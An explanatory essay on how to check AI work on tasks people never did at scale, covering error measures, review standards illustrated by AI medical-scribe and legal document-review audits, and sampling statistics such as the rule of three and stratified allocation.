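# Checking AI work on tasks that humans never performed at scale

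## What is missing when AI does work that people never did?

Santa Clara County, California, keeps more than 24 million property records, totaling over 84 million pages. A 2021 state law requires the county to find and strike the clauses in them that once barred people from homes because of their race. In *AI for Scaling Legal Reform*, Surani, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) estimated that staff would need about 160 years to read everything, and described an AI system that processed 5.2 million of the pages in six days.

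People could have compared every provision of a legal code with every other, or run and written up thousands of small experiments, but nobody did so at scale because the wages would have exceeded the benefit. AI lowers the cost of this work, but checking whether the results are right is a separate problem, and the usual solutions depend more than one might expect on people having done the work before.

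Someone who checks familiar work can rely on four things. The most basic is a set of reference answers, which the checker treats as correct and scores outputs against. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of fraud detection. Analysts mark each transaction in a batch as fraudulent or not, the model classifies the same batch, and the developer compares the two. Without the analysts' marks, the developer can't score the model's outputs. Huyen points out that people often turn to AI because experts are too expensive, too slow or unavailable, so reference answers tend to be missing in just the cases where AI is most attractive.

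A human baseline, the measured accuracy of people doing the same task, provides a standard for judging an AI system's score. Suppose a county uses an AI system that catches 90% of the unlawful clauses in a set of deeds. The system is an improvement if experienced clerks catch 80%, but worse than what the county had if they catch 99%. If clerks have never done the job at scale, the county has no baseline and has to decide whether 90% is good enough based on the consequences of a missed clause.

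New work also lacks an error history, a record of past mistakes and their consequences. An accountant who reviews expense claims may know from earlier years that the most common problem is duplicate receipts, and will check for those first. No such record exists for new work, and data on AI use is a poor substitute. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a report by a research group that tracks the technology, drew on a survey of 1,106 employed Americans. Respondents used 66% of AI outputs as they came or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or redid 5%. Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing is not a direct measure of quality. The 5% is therefore not an error rate, since workers don't edit mistakes they fail to notice.

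The fourth support is trained reviewers, who have done enough of the work to sense when a plausible result is wrong. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers about their use of AI. One security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and thought that only someone with experience would have seen the danger. Some colleagues worried that they would lose such judgement as they handed more coding to Claude. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because supervising the model takes skills that relying on it may weaken. When people have never done the work, they have had no chance to develop those skills.

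All four supports are by-products of people doing a job for years, arguing about the hard cases and getting blamed for the mistakes. For new work, an organisation can pay people to mark a few hundred items to produce reference answers, and measure how well other people do on the same items. It can also give reviewers some practice. An error history is harder to create because it takes time and real consequences to build up, so a checker mostly has to begin without one.

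### How common such work is

Surveys suggest that much AI-assisted work is new in some sense, though none measures the share cleanly. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated on average that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. They mentioned scaling up projects, interactive data dashboards, useful but tedious work such as documentation and testing, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand.

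The 27% figure is less reliable than it looks. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands of 0–20%, 20–40% and so on. If the researchers averaged the midpoints of the bands, the true average could be anywhere between 17% and 37%. The respondents also gave their names to their employer, which sells Claude, and about half of them had volunteered in response to posts on internal channels, so enthusiasts may well be over-represented. The figure is also more than a year old, from a time when Claude Opus 4 was among the strongest models.

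A poll of the general public gives a lower number. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,021 American adults for Epoch AI in March 2026, and asked the 719 who had a job and had used AI in the past week whether they had started doing new tasks at work that they would not have done without it. Of these, 15% said yes, 79% said no and 6% were unsure. Sampling error alone is about two and a half points either way. The 15% is a share of employed people who had recently used AI, though it is sometimes taken for a share of all workers, which is almost certainly smaller. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports 21% among those who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. Epoch AI did not collect detailed examples of the tasks.

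Companies that sell AI report much larger figures. Microsoft (2026) surveyed 20,000 workers in ten countries who use AI, and 58% said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier. In OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), 75% of users said they could complete tasks they previously could not. Anthropic surveyed 81,000 Claude users. According to The Decoder's *Claude survey*, a news report on the results, 48% of those who described a specific productivity effect named a wider range of abilities and 40% named speed, though the sample had a significant bias.

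All of these are self-reports, and the gap between 15% and 75% probably reflects the wording of the questions as much as any real difference. A survey of what workers *could* not do before counts the marketing manager who now writes a small program. That is new to the manager, but programmers have written such programs for decades and know how to test them and what tends to break, so a manager who asks a colleague can get all four supports. Anthropic's question comes closest to the work at issue here, because it covered work that "no one would have done" without Claude. Even so, much of what its staff listed is familiar. Software teams, for example, knew what good documentation was long before they had time to write it. The surveys therefore support the claim that AI produces many outputs with no human-made counterpart to compare them with. They don't measure how much of this work is new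 to every profession, but that share must be much smaller.

Without a human version of the work for comparison, even the time AI saves is hard to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked 349 technical workers how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created. The two measures can differ when AI changes which tasks people take on. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI quickly build an interactive dashboard for some data. If the researcher would never have built the dashboard by hand, it is strange to count the hours that would have taken as time saved.

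The volume of AI work is easier to document. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is an extreme case, but at that ratio nobody checks everything, so people have to decide which outputs to check and what they can infer from them about the rest.

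### Three kinds of task

The answer depends on what makes the work hard to check, and here three kinds of task need to be kept apart.

In a **bulk task**, each item is easy but there are far too many of them. Most people could read a typed deed and say whether it bars buyers by race, but they could not read 24 million deeds. Bulk tasks are the easiest kind to check, because people can supply the missing reference answers for a random sample of some hundreds of items, and these can be compared with the AI's answers. The work required depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the collection.

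In a **hard-to-judge task**, even a single item is difficult to check. Huyen compares this to mathematics homework, where most people can tell when a first grader's solution is wrong but few can tell when a doctoral student's is. A book summary is a more ordinary example. Anyone can reject gibberish, but if the summary reads well, the checker may have to read the book, verify facts and draw on knowledge of the subject. Sampling still reduces the number of outputs to mark, but it doesn't reduce the effort of marking each one or the risk that the mark is wrong, and two competent people may disagree over whether there is an error at all. One engineer in Anthropic's interviews praised Claude for everything "where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", a description that excludes hard-to-judge tasks.

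Checking a **completeness claim** mostly means looking for what the output left out. Suppose a legislature asks for every provision in its code that requires a printed report, and receives a list of 300. A lawyer can confirm that all 300 belong there, but the list may still lack 40 others. The extreme case is a claim of absence, such as "Nothing in the code conflicts with anything else." For a code of 10,000 provisions, that claim covers 49,995,000 pairs (10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2). A single conflict is enough to refute it, but checking a thousand pairs without finding one leaves nearly fifty million unread. Any evidence against the claim is in the unflagged pool, meaning everything the AI looked at and left out.

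Real projects mix these. Checking whether each flagged clause in the deeds is unlawful is a bulk task, but saying that the county has found all the unlawful clauses is a completeness claim. An AI-written research paper is hard to judge, and if it states that no earlier study has tried the same thing, it also makes a claim of absence. A check that suits one part of a project may be worthless for another, so it helps to sort the statements in an output by kind.

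### Counting the errors

Bulk tasks and completeness claims share a few terms, which are easiest to explain with counts. Suppose an AI system searches 1,000 documents for a certain type of clause, and 50 of them contain it. The system flags 60 documents, of which 45 contain the clause.

| | Contains the clause | Does not contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged it | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| AI left it out | 5 | 935 | 940 |
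| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

**Prevalence** is the share of documents in the collection that are of the kind sought, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. **Precision** is the share of flagged documents that are of that kind, here 45 of 60, or 75%. **Recall** is the share of documents of that kind that the AI flagged, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, but low recall is usually worse because nobody reviews the documents the AI didn't flag.

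Accuracy, the figure that people quote most readily, is the share of all 1,000 documents that the system classified correctly. Here that is 45 + 935 = 980, or 98%. This high score comes mostly from the 935 documents without the clause that the system correctly left unflagged. A program that flagged nothing would score 95% on this collection, with a recall of zero. If only 20 of the documents contained the clause, the same program would score 98%.

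Rarity does further damage when a system moves from a test set to a real collection. Let the false alarm rate be the share of irrelevant documents that the system flags, here 15 of 950, or about 1.6%. Then

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)).

If the same system, with the same recall and false alarm rate, is run on a million documents of which 1,000 contain the clause (a prevalence of 0.1%), it finds 900 of those 1,000. It also flags about 15,800 of the 999,000 irrelevant documents. Precision falls from 75% to about 5%, so a reviewer has to open 18 or 19 flagged documents for each real clause. Yet accuracy rises slightly, to 98.4%. Only the collection has changed, so precision measured on a test set rich in examples may be a poor guide to precision on a county's archive.

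The table is also misleading because it has a number in every cell. After a real search, the county knows only the totals on the right, 60 documents flagged and 940 left out. Reading the 60 will show that 45 are relevant and 15 are not, which gives the precision. The 5 missed documents are scattered through the other 940, about one in 188, and a reviewer who reads only the flagged documents will never see them.

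To fill in the cells without reading everything, people have to read a sample, and how they choose it matters a great deal. A **random audit** checks outputs drawn by chance with known probabilities. Suppose a reviewer draws 20 of the 60 flagged documents at random and finds 5 of them wrong. Each document had a one-in-three chance of selection, so each error found represents three in the full set, for an estimated total of 15. With a sample that small, the estimate could easily be off by several, but the reviewer can calculate the uncertainty.

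A **spot-check** is a check of outputs that somebody chose for convenience or out of suspicion. (Huyen uses the word more loosely, for checking any subset.) Suppose the reviewer instead picks the 20 documents that look oddest, and 10 turn out to be wrong. Those errors are worth finding, and a sharp-eyed reviewer will often find more this way than by random sampling. But any number of the other 40 documents could be wrong, and the result doesn't help to estimate how many. Anthropic's engineers said that they like to delegate work that they can "sniff-check", but even if a sniff-check finds no errors, almost any error rate is possible in the outputs that nobody checked.

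## What counts as an error when there is no agreed standard?

The counts above assumed that a document either contains the clause or does not, but real outputs are often more debatable. Suppose a county's system flags a deed that mentions an old racial covenant only to cancel it. One reviewer may call that a false alarm, while another may want every such mention listed. If the county has many of these deeds, the two reviewers will report different precision for the same outputs, even though both read the deeds correctly.

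To settle such cases, a checker needs a **review standard**, a written rule for what to count as an error. An error rate therefore depends on both the work and the standard, and a rate published without its standard is hard to interpret. Two studies from 2026 measured how much the standard matters in practice.

### An audit of AI medical scribes

An AI medical scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which a clinician then reads and signs. Doctors have written such notes for generations, but checking every note against a recording of the consultation is new. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) did this for three commercial products in *One note in three*, running 142 consultations through them and collecting 565 notes. The material consisted of British consultations between clinicians and actors, simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios that the researchers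 wrote, so no real patients took part.

An AI model checked each note twelve times, looking for a particular kind of mistake on each of the first eleven passes and for any other mistake on the last. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then reviewed those 5,898. Each read the full note and transcript and was told to refute the candidate error if it could defensibly do so. A third model decided when they disagreed. This panel upheld 618 of the candidates it reviewed, about one in ten, in 177 notes (31.3% of all notes). Because several passes often caught the same mistake, the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

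Some of these are errors by any standard. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Other errors are partly due to the set-up, because the products had no patient records to take names and dates from. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of affected notes falls to 24.8%.

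The researchers then tested their own method by having Claude Opus 5 review all 1,295 candidates from 115 of the notes again, with the same evidence and settings but a different instruction. Originally, they had told the model to reject anything that was clinically immaterial, a normal documentation convention or a justified inference, and to reject when in doubt. This time, they described an informal reviewer about to sign off the note and asked, "would you flag this back to the person who wrote it?", even if the point was minor or arguable. The share of candidates upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

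| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld, of 1,295 | Notes with an upheld error, of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to refute | 121 (9.3%) | 32 (27.8%) |
| GPT-5.5, told to refute | 230 (17.8%) | 63 (54.8%) |
| Full panel, told to refute | 134 (10.3%) | 32 (27.8%) |
| Claude Opus 5, told to review as if before sign-off | 1,023 (79.0%) | 111 (96.5%) |

So between 28% and 97% of the same notes contain an error, depending on who reviews them and how. The choice of model mattered too, since GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude under the same instruction. A few sentences of instruction changed the results far more than adding the second model and the tiebreak to Claude's verdicts, which moved the share of candidates upheld by only one percentage point.

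The two kinds of reviewer disagreed about whether it mattered that text was under the wrong heading. In this sample, the panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about such text and the sign-off review upheld 88.5%, although both could see where the text was.

The rate is not necessarily arbitrary. All 134 candidates that the panel upheld also survived the sign-off review, so the two standards agree on those errors and differ on how many others to count. The 79.0% is a share of allegations that a model had already picked out as important, so it doesn't measure how much of a typical note is wrong.

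Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidates the panel had upheld. The first, who is one of the authors, accepted 20 of 21 upheld findings. The second, who had no other part in the study, accepted 12 of 12. The samples were small, so the first result is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 77% to 99%. The clinicians also accepted all 13 of the refused candidates they saw. The panel had rated these candidates as highly important but refused them anyway, so they are not typical refusals. Still, the result suggests that the clinicians' own standard was closer to the sign-off instruction than to the panel's. Another possible explanation is that people tend to agree when they are shown a flagged error. The clinicians accepted 45 of 46 items in all, and the researchers had not included any allegations that they knew to be false.

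Employees of Composo ran the audit. The company sells evaluation tools, so it has some interest in the finding that evaluation is difficult. They used none of its products in the measurements, and they released their prompts and verdicts. Finding and reviewing the errors cost about $530 in model fees, so others can repeat the work cheaply on their own notes. The audit included no notes written by doctors, so it can't show whether the scribes do better or worse than the people they replace.

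Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, found a similar effect in notes from 100 consultations. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software. When an AI judge counted anything not explicitly stated in the conversation as invented, the mean rate of invented content was 35.2%. When they let the judge accept reasonable medical inferences, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. Under the literal rule, a note that says "likely ulcer" counts as wrong if the patient only described burning stomach pain and taking antacids, although drawing that conclusion is part of a doctor's job.

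Vachhani and colleagues conclude that the second standard is the right one. Their evidence is weaker than the matching averages suggest, because a judge and a human can report the same rate while flagging different statements. The second judge also had access to a medical knowledge base, so the two judges differed in more than the wording of the standard.

### A legal review and its disputed answer key

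Reference answers are unstable even in document review for lawsuits, which people have done at scale for decades. Parties to a large case must hand over the documents relevant to it, and law firms have long paid teams to read documents by the tens of thousands. The profession relies on trained reviewers, written protocols and checking methods that courts accept.

In 2026 the American law firm Redgrave tested aiR, an AI review tool made by the company Relativity, on 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid-industry papers. *Results Are In*, a summary by Redgrave partner Keeling on Relativity's blog, explains that a document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence that someone had complied with federal requirements, violated them or recklessly disregarded them. The AI workflow took about 18 hours of attorney time, while a team of 24 people took about 1,123 hours using older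 software that learns from reviewers' decisions which documents to show next. *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), a statement by Cimplifi, the company that ran the team's review, says the team did not know it was part of a study.

A legal expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's results, and judged 73 of them relevant. Measured against those 73, recall was 87.7% for aiR and 64.4% for the team, and these figures made the headlines. The team had higher precision, at 39.2% compared with 28.6% for aiR.

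Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the two recall figures describe different tasks. In the team's process, the older software picked out documents, then junior lawyers read them and made the final decision. Documents that aiR picked out counted without a lawyer's review. The 64% therefore measures the older software and the lawyers together, while the 88% measures aiR alone.

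The AI's lead disappears when both systems are measured on the same task. If the lawyers have the final say over both sets of documents, aiR reaches 59.5% recall and the older software 64%. If every document the software picks out counts, whatever the lawyers decided about it, aiR reaches 88% and the older software 97.2%. The 97.2% makes the older software look better than it is, because it had sent the lawyers 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection, while aiR had flagged less than a quarter of the sample. Cormack and Grossman accept that the cost of having lawyers review so many documents would probably make this use of the older software disproportionate, and they conclude only that the two approaches are comparable. They also have a stake in the result, since they developed the rival methods that they report as equal or better.

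The lawyers' filter lowers recall so much because they rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. If those lawyers make the final decision, recall measured against that expert's judgments can't be much above 66%, however good the software is. The 23-point gap was largely due to disagreement between the lawyers and the expert.

Cormack and Grossman measure such disagreement by **overlap**, also called the Jaccard index:

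overlap = documents both reviewers marked relevant ÷ documents at least one of them marked relevant.

The overlap between the expert and the junior lawyers was 0.322. The published percentages are consistent with the expert marking 73 documents as relevant, the lawyers marking about 124, and 48 being on both lists. Together they therefore marked 73 + 124 − 48 = 149 different documents, and 48 ÷ 149 = 0.322. On the same counts, they gave the same answer for about 899 of the 1,000 documents, but most of those were irrelevant documents that both would have dismissed easily. Overlap leaves these out, for the same reason that accuracy is a poor measure when the thing sought is rare.

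An overlap of 0.322 is ordinary for this profession. Cormack and Grossman list earlier studies in which pairs of professional reviews had overlaps between 0.158 and 0.350. Even when one archivist judged the same records twice, his two sets of decisions overlapped by only 0.602 to 0.806, depending on the category.

After the blind review, the researchers showed Redgrave's expert aiR's reasons for 151 documents that the tool had flagged and he had marked as irrelevant, and he changed 10 of them to relevant. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR*, a critical reading for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, that the expert's first pass had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Nobody tested whether aiR's reasons could also have led him to change documents from relevant to irrelevant. The second look covered only documents that aiR had flagged, so any change he made was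 bound to improve its score. Without another expert to check him, it is impossible to say whether the changes that aiR's reasons persuaded him to make were correct.

Cameron also reports that the team's own quality check had put the review's recall at 100%, compared with 64% by the expert's judgement. The check sampled documents that the process had set aside, but it could not detect a relevant document that a lawyer had read and wrongly rejected.

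Researchers who sort interview transcripts and other texts into categories face the same difficulty. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues object in *Agreement Is Not Quality* that nearly all tests of AI on this work measure its agreement with human coders, and they report evidence against treating those coders as the standard. Human judgments are likely to be even less reliable as a standard for a new task, because the people who mark the first few hundred items have no shared practice to draw on. But they can write down what they are looking for and find out where they disagree before they start counting errors.

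### Building a standard for a new task

The first step is to write the rules. *Beyond the Bar*, a paper on the use of AI in legal review, describes protocols that senior lawyers write for each case, ranging from a few pages to dozens. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of written criteria for judging AI outputs, recommends stating each criterion explicitly, showing how the criteria relate, keeping them separate enough to judge one at a time, and wording them so that different people can reach the same verdict.

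Borderline cases are the hard part. In the scribe audit, for example, the panel accepted a mention anywhere in the note, so a fact in the wrong section did not count as missing. Fox and colleagues had a model re-examine 40 of the alleged omissions that the panel had rejected, and it attributed 10 of the rejections to this rule. An auditor who required each fact to be in its proper section would count more omissions. Either rule is defensible, but reviewers need to know which one to apply.

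Rules that look complete often fail when people apply them. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, gives the example of a user who asks for a column of totals in one sheet of a workbook, with the other sheets left unchanged. A reasonable checklist would cover whether the column exists, the totals are right and the other sheets are unmodified. If one AI system fills the column with formulas and another pastes in fixed numbers, both pass, although the fixed numbers will be wrong as soon as someone edits the data. If a third system restyles a header on another sheet, its result depends on whether the reviewer counts that as a modification.

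Hasanbeig and colleagues distinguish four kinds of defect in a list of criteria. A criterion may require something the task doesn't, the list may lack a criterion for a difference that matters, or a criterion may be too vague for any evidence to settle. The fourth is a criterion that every attempt passes or every attempt fails, though this is only a warning sign, since every attempt may follow a sensible safety rule. All four become visible only when somebody applies the criteria to real attempts, preferably a mix of good and bad ones.

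A pilot lets reviewers try the draft rules on perhaps a hundred outputs and change their minds about what counts as an error. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift", in which people tend to revise their criteria as they grade, much as teachers adjust a marking scheme once they have seen the common mistakes. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) makes the same point against scoring tools that expect users to state all their criteria at the start.

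Two reviewers should mark the pilot outputs independently and record their answers before they see the AI's reasons, given what happened to Redgrave's expert. Suppose they check 100 flagged deeds. One marks 12 as errors, the other marks 15, and 9 deeds are on both lists. Their overlap is 9 ÷ (12 + 15 − 9) = 0.5. A third person, the adjudicator, then examines the 9 deeds that only one reviewer marked. If 7 of them are deeds that cancel an old covenant, the rules have a gap that one more sentence can close. If the 9 deeds have nothing in common, the reviewers may need more practice, or the task may be harder to judge than it looked.

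After revising the rules, the team should repeat the exercise on fresh outputs, because the revised rules will naturally suit the outputs they were adjusted to fit. Repairs can also make things worse. Hasanbeig and colleagues had AI agents audit 19 repairs that the system had made after comparing attempts by three AI models. The agents judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful, including some that accepted a mistake all three models had made. They also found that the benchmark's reference workbook was wrong in 11 of the 19 cases. An adjudicator should therefore be willing to overrule the reference answer, but not merely because AI models agree.

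Once the reviewers apply the rules consistently, the team freezes them, with a date and version number, before drawing the audit sample. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a blog post from an association of legal-review specialists, lists changing reviewers' instructions during a review as one cause of distorted results. If reviewers relax a rule halfway through, the later outputs will seem better than the earlier ones. A team that can still edit the rules after seeing the results may also unintentionally drift towards the version that gives the rate it hoped for. According to the post, telling reviewers that everything in front of them has already been judged irrelevant is another source of bias.

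New kinds of case will still turn up after the freeze. Reviewers can mark these under the existing rules and list them for the next version. If a rule proves so bad that it has to change at once, they need to mark the earlier outputs again. Changing the AI model requires another pilot, since the new model may make mistakes that the old rules don't cover.

### A strict standard, a lenient one, or both

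The team also has to decide how severe the rules should be. Here a strict standard means one that is strict on the work, and so counts more errors. (Fox and colleagues use the word the other way round. Their "strict" instruction made errors hard to prove, which was lenient on the notes.)

The best argument for strictness is that a lenient standard favours errors that are easy to prove, which may not be the most serious ones. The scribe panel upheld 32.2% of alleged errors in doses and measurements, where a reviewer can compare two numbers. It upheld only 6.1% of alleged omissions and 4.5% of complaints that a note recorded plans or possibilities as done or definite. Mistakes of that last kind can be dangerous. For example, one note recorded a heart tracing as performed when the clinic had yet to arrange it. The two groups of upheld findings that most resemble this example contained 46 findings,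 and 44 of them received the highest severity grade.

A strict standard can also flag so much that the results stop being useful. Knowing that 96.5% of notes contain an error doesn't help a clinician decide which to reread. Products become harder to compare too. Under the panel's instruction, the share of candidates upheld was about four and a half times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the sign-off instruction it was only 1.2 times as high, and the two worst products changed places. Vachhani and colleagues add that training systems to satisfy a strict standard can do harm, because a scribe that learns to avoid every inference may leave out the diagnosis. They also recognise that leniency can be dangerous, and even their lenient rules count a specific medicine or dose as an error if it has no basis in the conversation.

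Neither standard suits every purpose, so there is a good case for publishing both error rates, along with the wording of the rules. Reviewers can mark the same sample under each standard. The choice of standard hardly matters if the rates are 2% and 3%, but if they are 28% and 97%, readers need to see some of the disputed cases before relying on either figure.

Comparisons still require the same standard on both sides. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's evaluation that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of notes that physicians wrote for the same consultations. Anyone who saw only the 31% would overestimate the difference. The issue already affects purchasing. NHS England requires organisations that adopt AI scribes to obtain the supplier's error rate, but according to Fox and colleagues it provides no standard for measuring it. A buyer comparing two suppliers therefore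 has to ask for their review standards as well, or audit both products under its own.

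## How many outputs must be checked to estimate the error rate?

Once reviewers agree on what counts as an error, they must decide how many outputs to check. Suppose an AI system has read a million deeds and given a verdict on each, and the county can afford to have people check 300 verdicts.

If reviewers check 300 of 1,000,000 verdicts and find them all right, the other 999,700 could still all be wrong, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 99.97%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives the limits that such checks establish on their own. The range narrows only because of how the reviewers picked the 300. If they picked them at random, with the same chance for every verdict, a collection full of errors would almost never produce a sample without any, and the probability of that is easy to calculate.

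If 10,000 of the million verdicts (1%) are wrong, each verdict drawn at random is right with probability very close to 0.99, so the probability that all 300 are right is about 0.99^300 = 0.049, or one in twenty. This calculation doesn't depend on how well people do the task, what mistakes the system tends to make, or whether the mistakes cluster in one decade of the archive, because the randomness comes from the draw. The method therefore works on the first day of a task that nobody has done before. However, reviewers must mark the 300 correctly. If they notice only half of the errors, every upper bound below should be about twice as high.

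The size of the collection matters only because each draw removes one output from it. The exact (hypergeometric) probability of a clean sample of n outputs, from a collection of N with W wrong, is

(N − W)/N × (N − W − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with n factors in all.

The simpler binomial formula, 0.99^300 in the example, is exact only if reviewers put each output back before drawing the next. For a million deeds, the two versions differ only in the fifth decimal place. The table shows the largest number of wrong outputs that would still leave at least a 5% chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300.

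| Outputs in the collection | Wrong outputs still plausible | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.80% |
| 10,000 | 97 | 0.97% |
| 1,000,000 | about 9,930 | 0.99% |
| 84,000,000 | about 830,000 | 0.99% |

Checking 300 pages tells an auditor nearly as much about Santa Clara's 84 million pages as it would about a collection of 10,000. The estimate is slightly more precise for the smaller collection because 300 pages are a noticeable share of it. Hoeffding proved in 1963 that a standard bound for sampling with replacement also holds for sampling without replacement, according to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023). An auditor who ignores the size of the collection therefore overestimates the uncertainty.

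### No errors in 300, and three errors in 300

To get an upper bound from a clean sample, one looks for the error rate p at which such a sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. If a county checks 300 of its million verdicts and finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, so it can't rule out 10,000 wrong verdicts.

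*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who trusted complication rates of zero too readily. Drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The 1% is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the sample, and the true rate may well be far lower.

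Tighter bounds require many more checks. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, reviewers need 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 checks without a single error, and to show that it is below 0.01%, they need 30,000. The true error rate must also be well below the bound for them to have a good chance of finding no errors. If the true rate is 0.05%, reviewers will find no errors in 3,000 checks only 22% of the time. Even at 0.01%, the chance is only 74%. If they find one error, they need about 4,700 checks in total to support the 0.1% bound.

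Now suppose the reviewers find three errors among the 300 deeds. The best estimate is 3 ÷ 300 = 1%, or 10,000 wrong verdicts. For an exact 95% interval, the lower end is the rate at which three or more errors would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would. That gives 0.21% to 2.89%, or between about 2,100 and 28,900 wrong verdicts. (The bound for the clean sample put the whole 5% on one side. On that basis the upper bound with three errors is about 2.6%.)

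An interval whose upper bound is fourteen times its lower bound may be enough to reject a bad system, but it can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. Adding checks narrows the interval slowly, because its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Twelve errors in 1,200 checks would give the same 1% estimate with an interval of about 0.5% to 1.7%, so four times as many checks would a little more than halve the width.

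### Checking some groups more heavily

Errors are rarely spread evenly. If an archive has 900,000 typed deeds and 100,000 handwritten ones, the AI probably does worse on the handwritten ones, so reviewers may want to check a larger share of them. This won't bias the estimate of the overall error rate if reviewers sample at random within each group, or **stratum**, and weight each group's error rate by its number of deeds.

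The overall error rate is the sum of the error rates in the groups, each multiplied by the group's share of the collection. The estimate replaces each unknown rate with the rate in that group's sample:

estimated error rate = (share of group 1 × error rate in sample 1) + (share of group 2 × error rate in sample 2) + …

Suppose an archive is 90% typed deeds and 10% handwritten ones, and reviewers find 2 errors in 207 typed deeds and 19 in 93 handwritten deeds. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the archive gives an estimate of 0.9 × 2/207 + 0.1 × 19/93 = 2.9%. Pooling the samples gives 21/300 = 7%, which is far too high because handwritten deeds make up 31% of the sample but only 10% of the archive.

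How should they divide 300 checks? The simplest rule is proportional allocation, which here means 270 typed and 30 handwritten deeds. It requires no knowledge of the error rates. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, aims for the smallest uncertainty. As Choi and colleagues set out, the variance of the weighted estimate is the sum over the groups of

share² × S² ÷ n × (1 − n/N),

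where n is the number of checks in the group, N is the group's size, and S² is approximately r(1 − r) for an error rate r. The last factor is close to 1 unless reviewers check a large part of the group. Ignoring it, one more check in a group lowers the variance by about share² × S² ÷ n². The best division is the one at which an extra check would help equally everywhere, because otherwise moving a check from one group to another would improve the estimate. That happens when n is proportional to share × S.

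If the error rates are 1% for typed deeds and 20% for handwritten ones, share × S is 0.9 × 0.099 = 0.090 for the typed deeds and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.040 for the handwritten, which gives the 207 and 93 above. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate, is 0.75 percentage points, compared with 0.91 under proportional allocation and 0.97 for a plain random sample. The gain is useful but modest, and it depends on guessing the rates before the audit.

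A pilot sample can supply the initial guess of each group's error rate. Choi and colleagues draw ten outputs from each group, estimate the error rates, and use them to divide the remaining checks among the groups. They add a small correction so that a group with no errors in its pilot isn't treated as having no uncertainty. The pilot results determine the size of the second sample, so simply pooling the two samples can bias the estimate. They instead count the pilot outputs as known and use the second sample to estimate the error rate among the group's remaining outputs.

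A November 2026 audit of CyberGym, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce known software flaws, shows how much the weighting can matter. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) had a language model judge twice whether the materials for each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks were consistent. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks. Reviewers who had not seen those labels then rechecked a random sample of 90, which drew more heavily on tasks labelled as faulty.

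| Label from the AI rounds | Tasks | Rechecked | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| "Fixed" program still has a flaw that fits the description | 149 | 25 | 2 |
| Three other kinds of inconsistency | 117 | 25 | 0 |

Two changes in 90 checks is an unweighted rate of 2.2%. Both changes came from a group that received 25 of the checks but makes up only about a tenth of the tasks, so the weighted rate is (149 ÷ 1,400) × (2 ÷ 25) = 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels.

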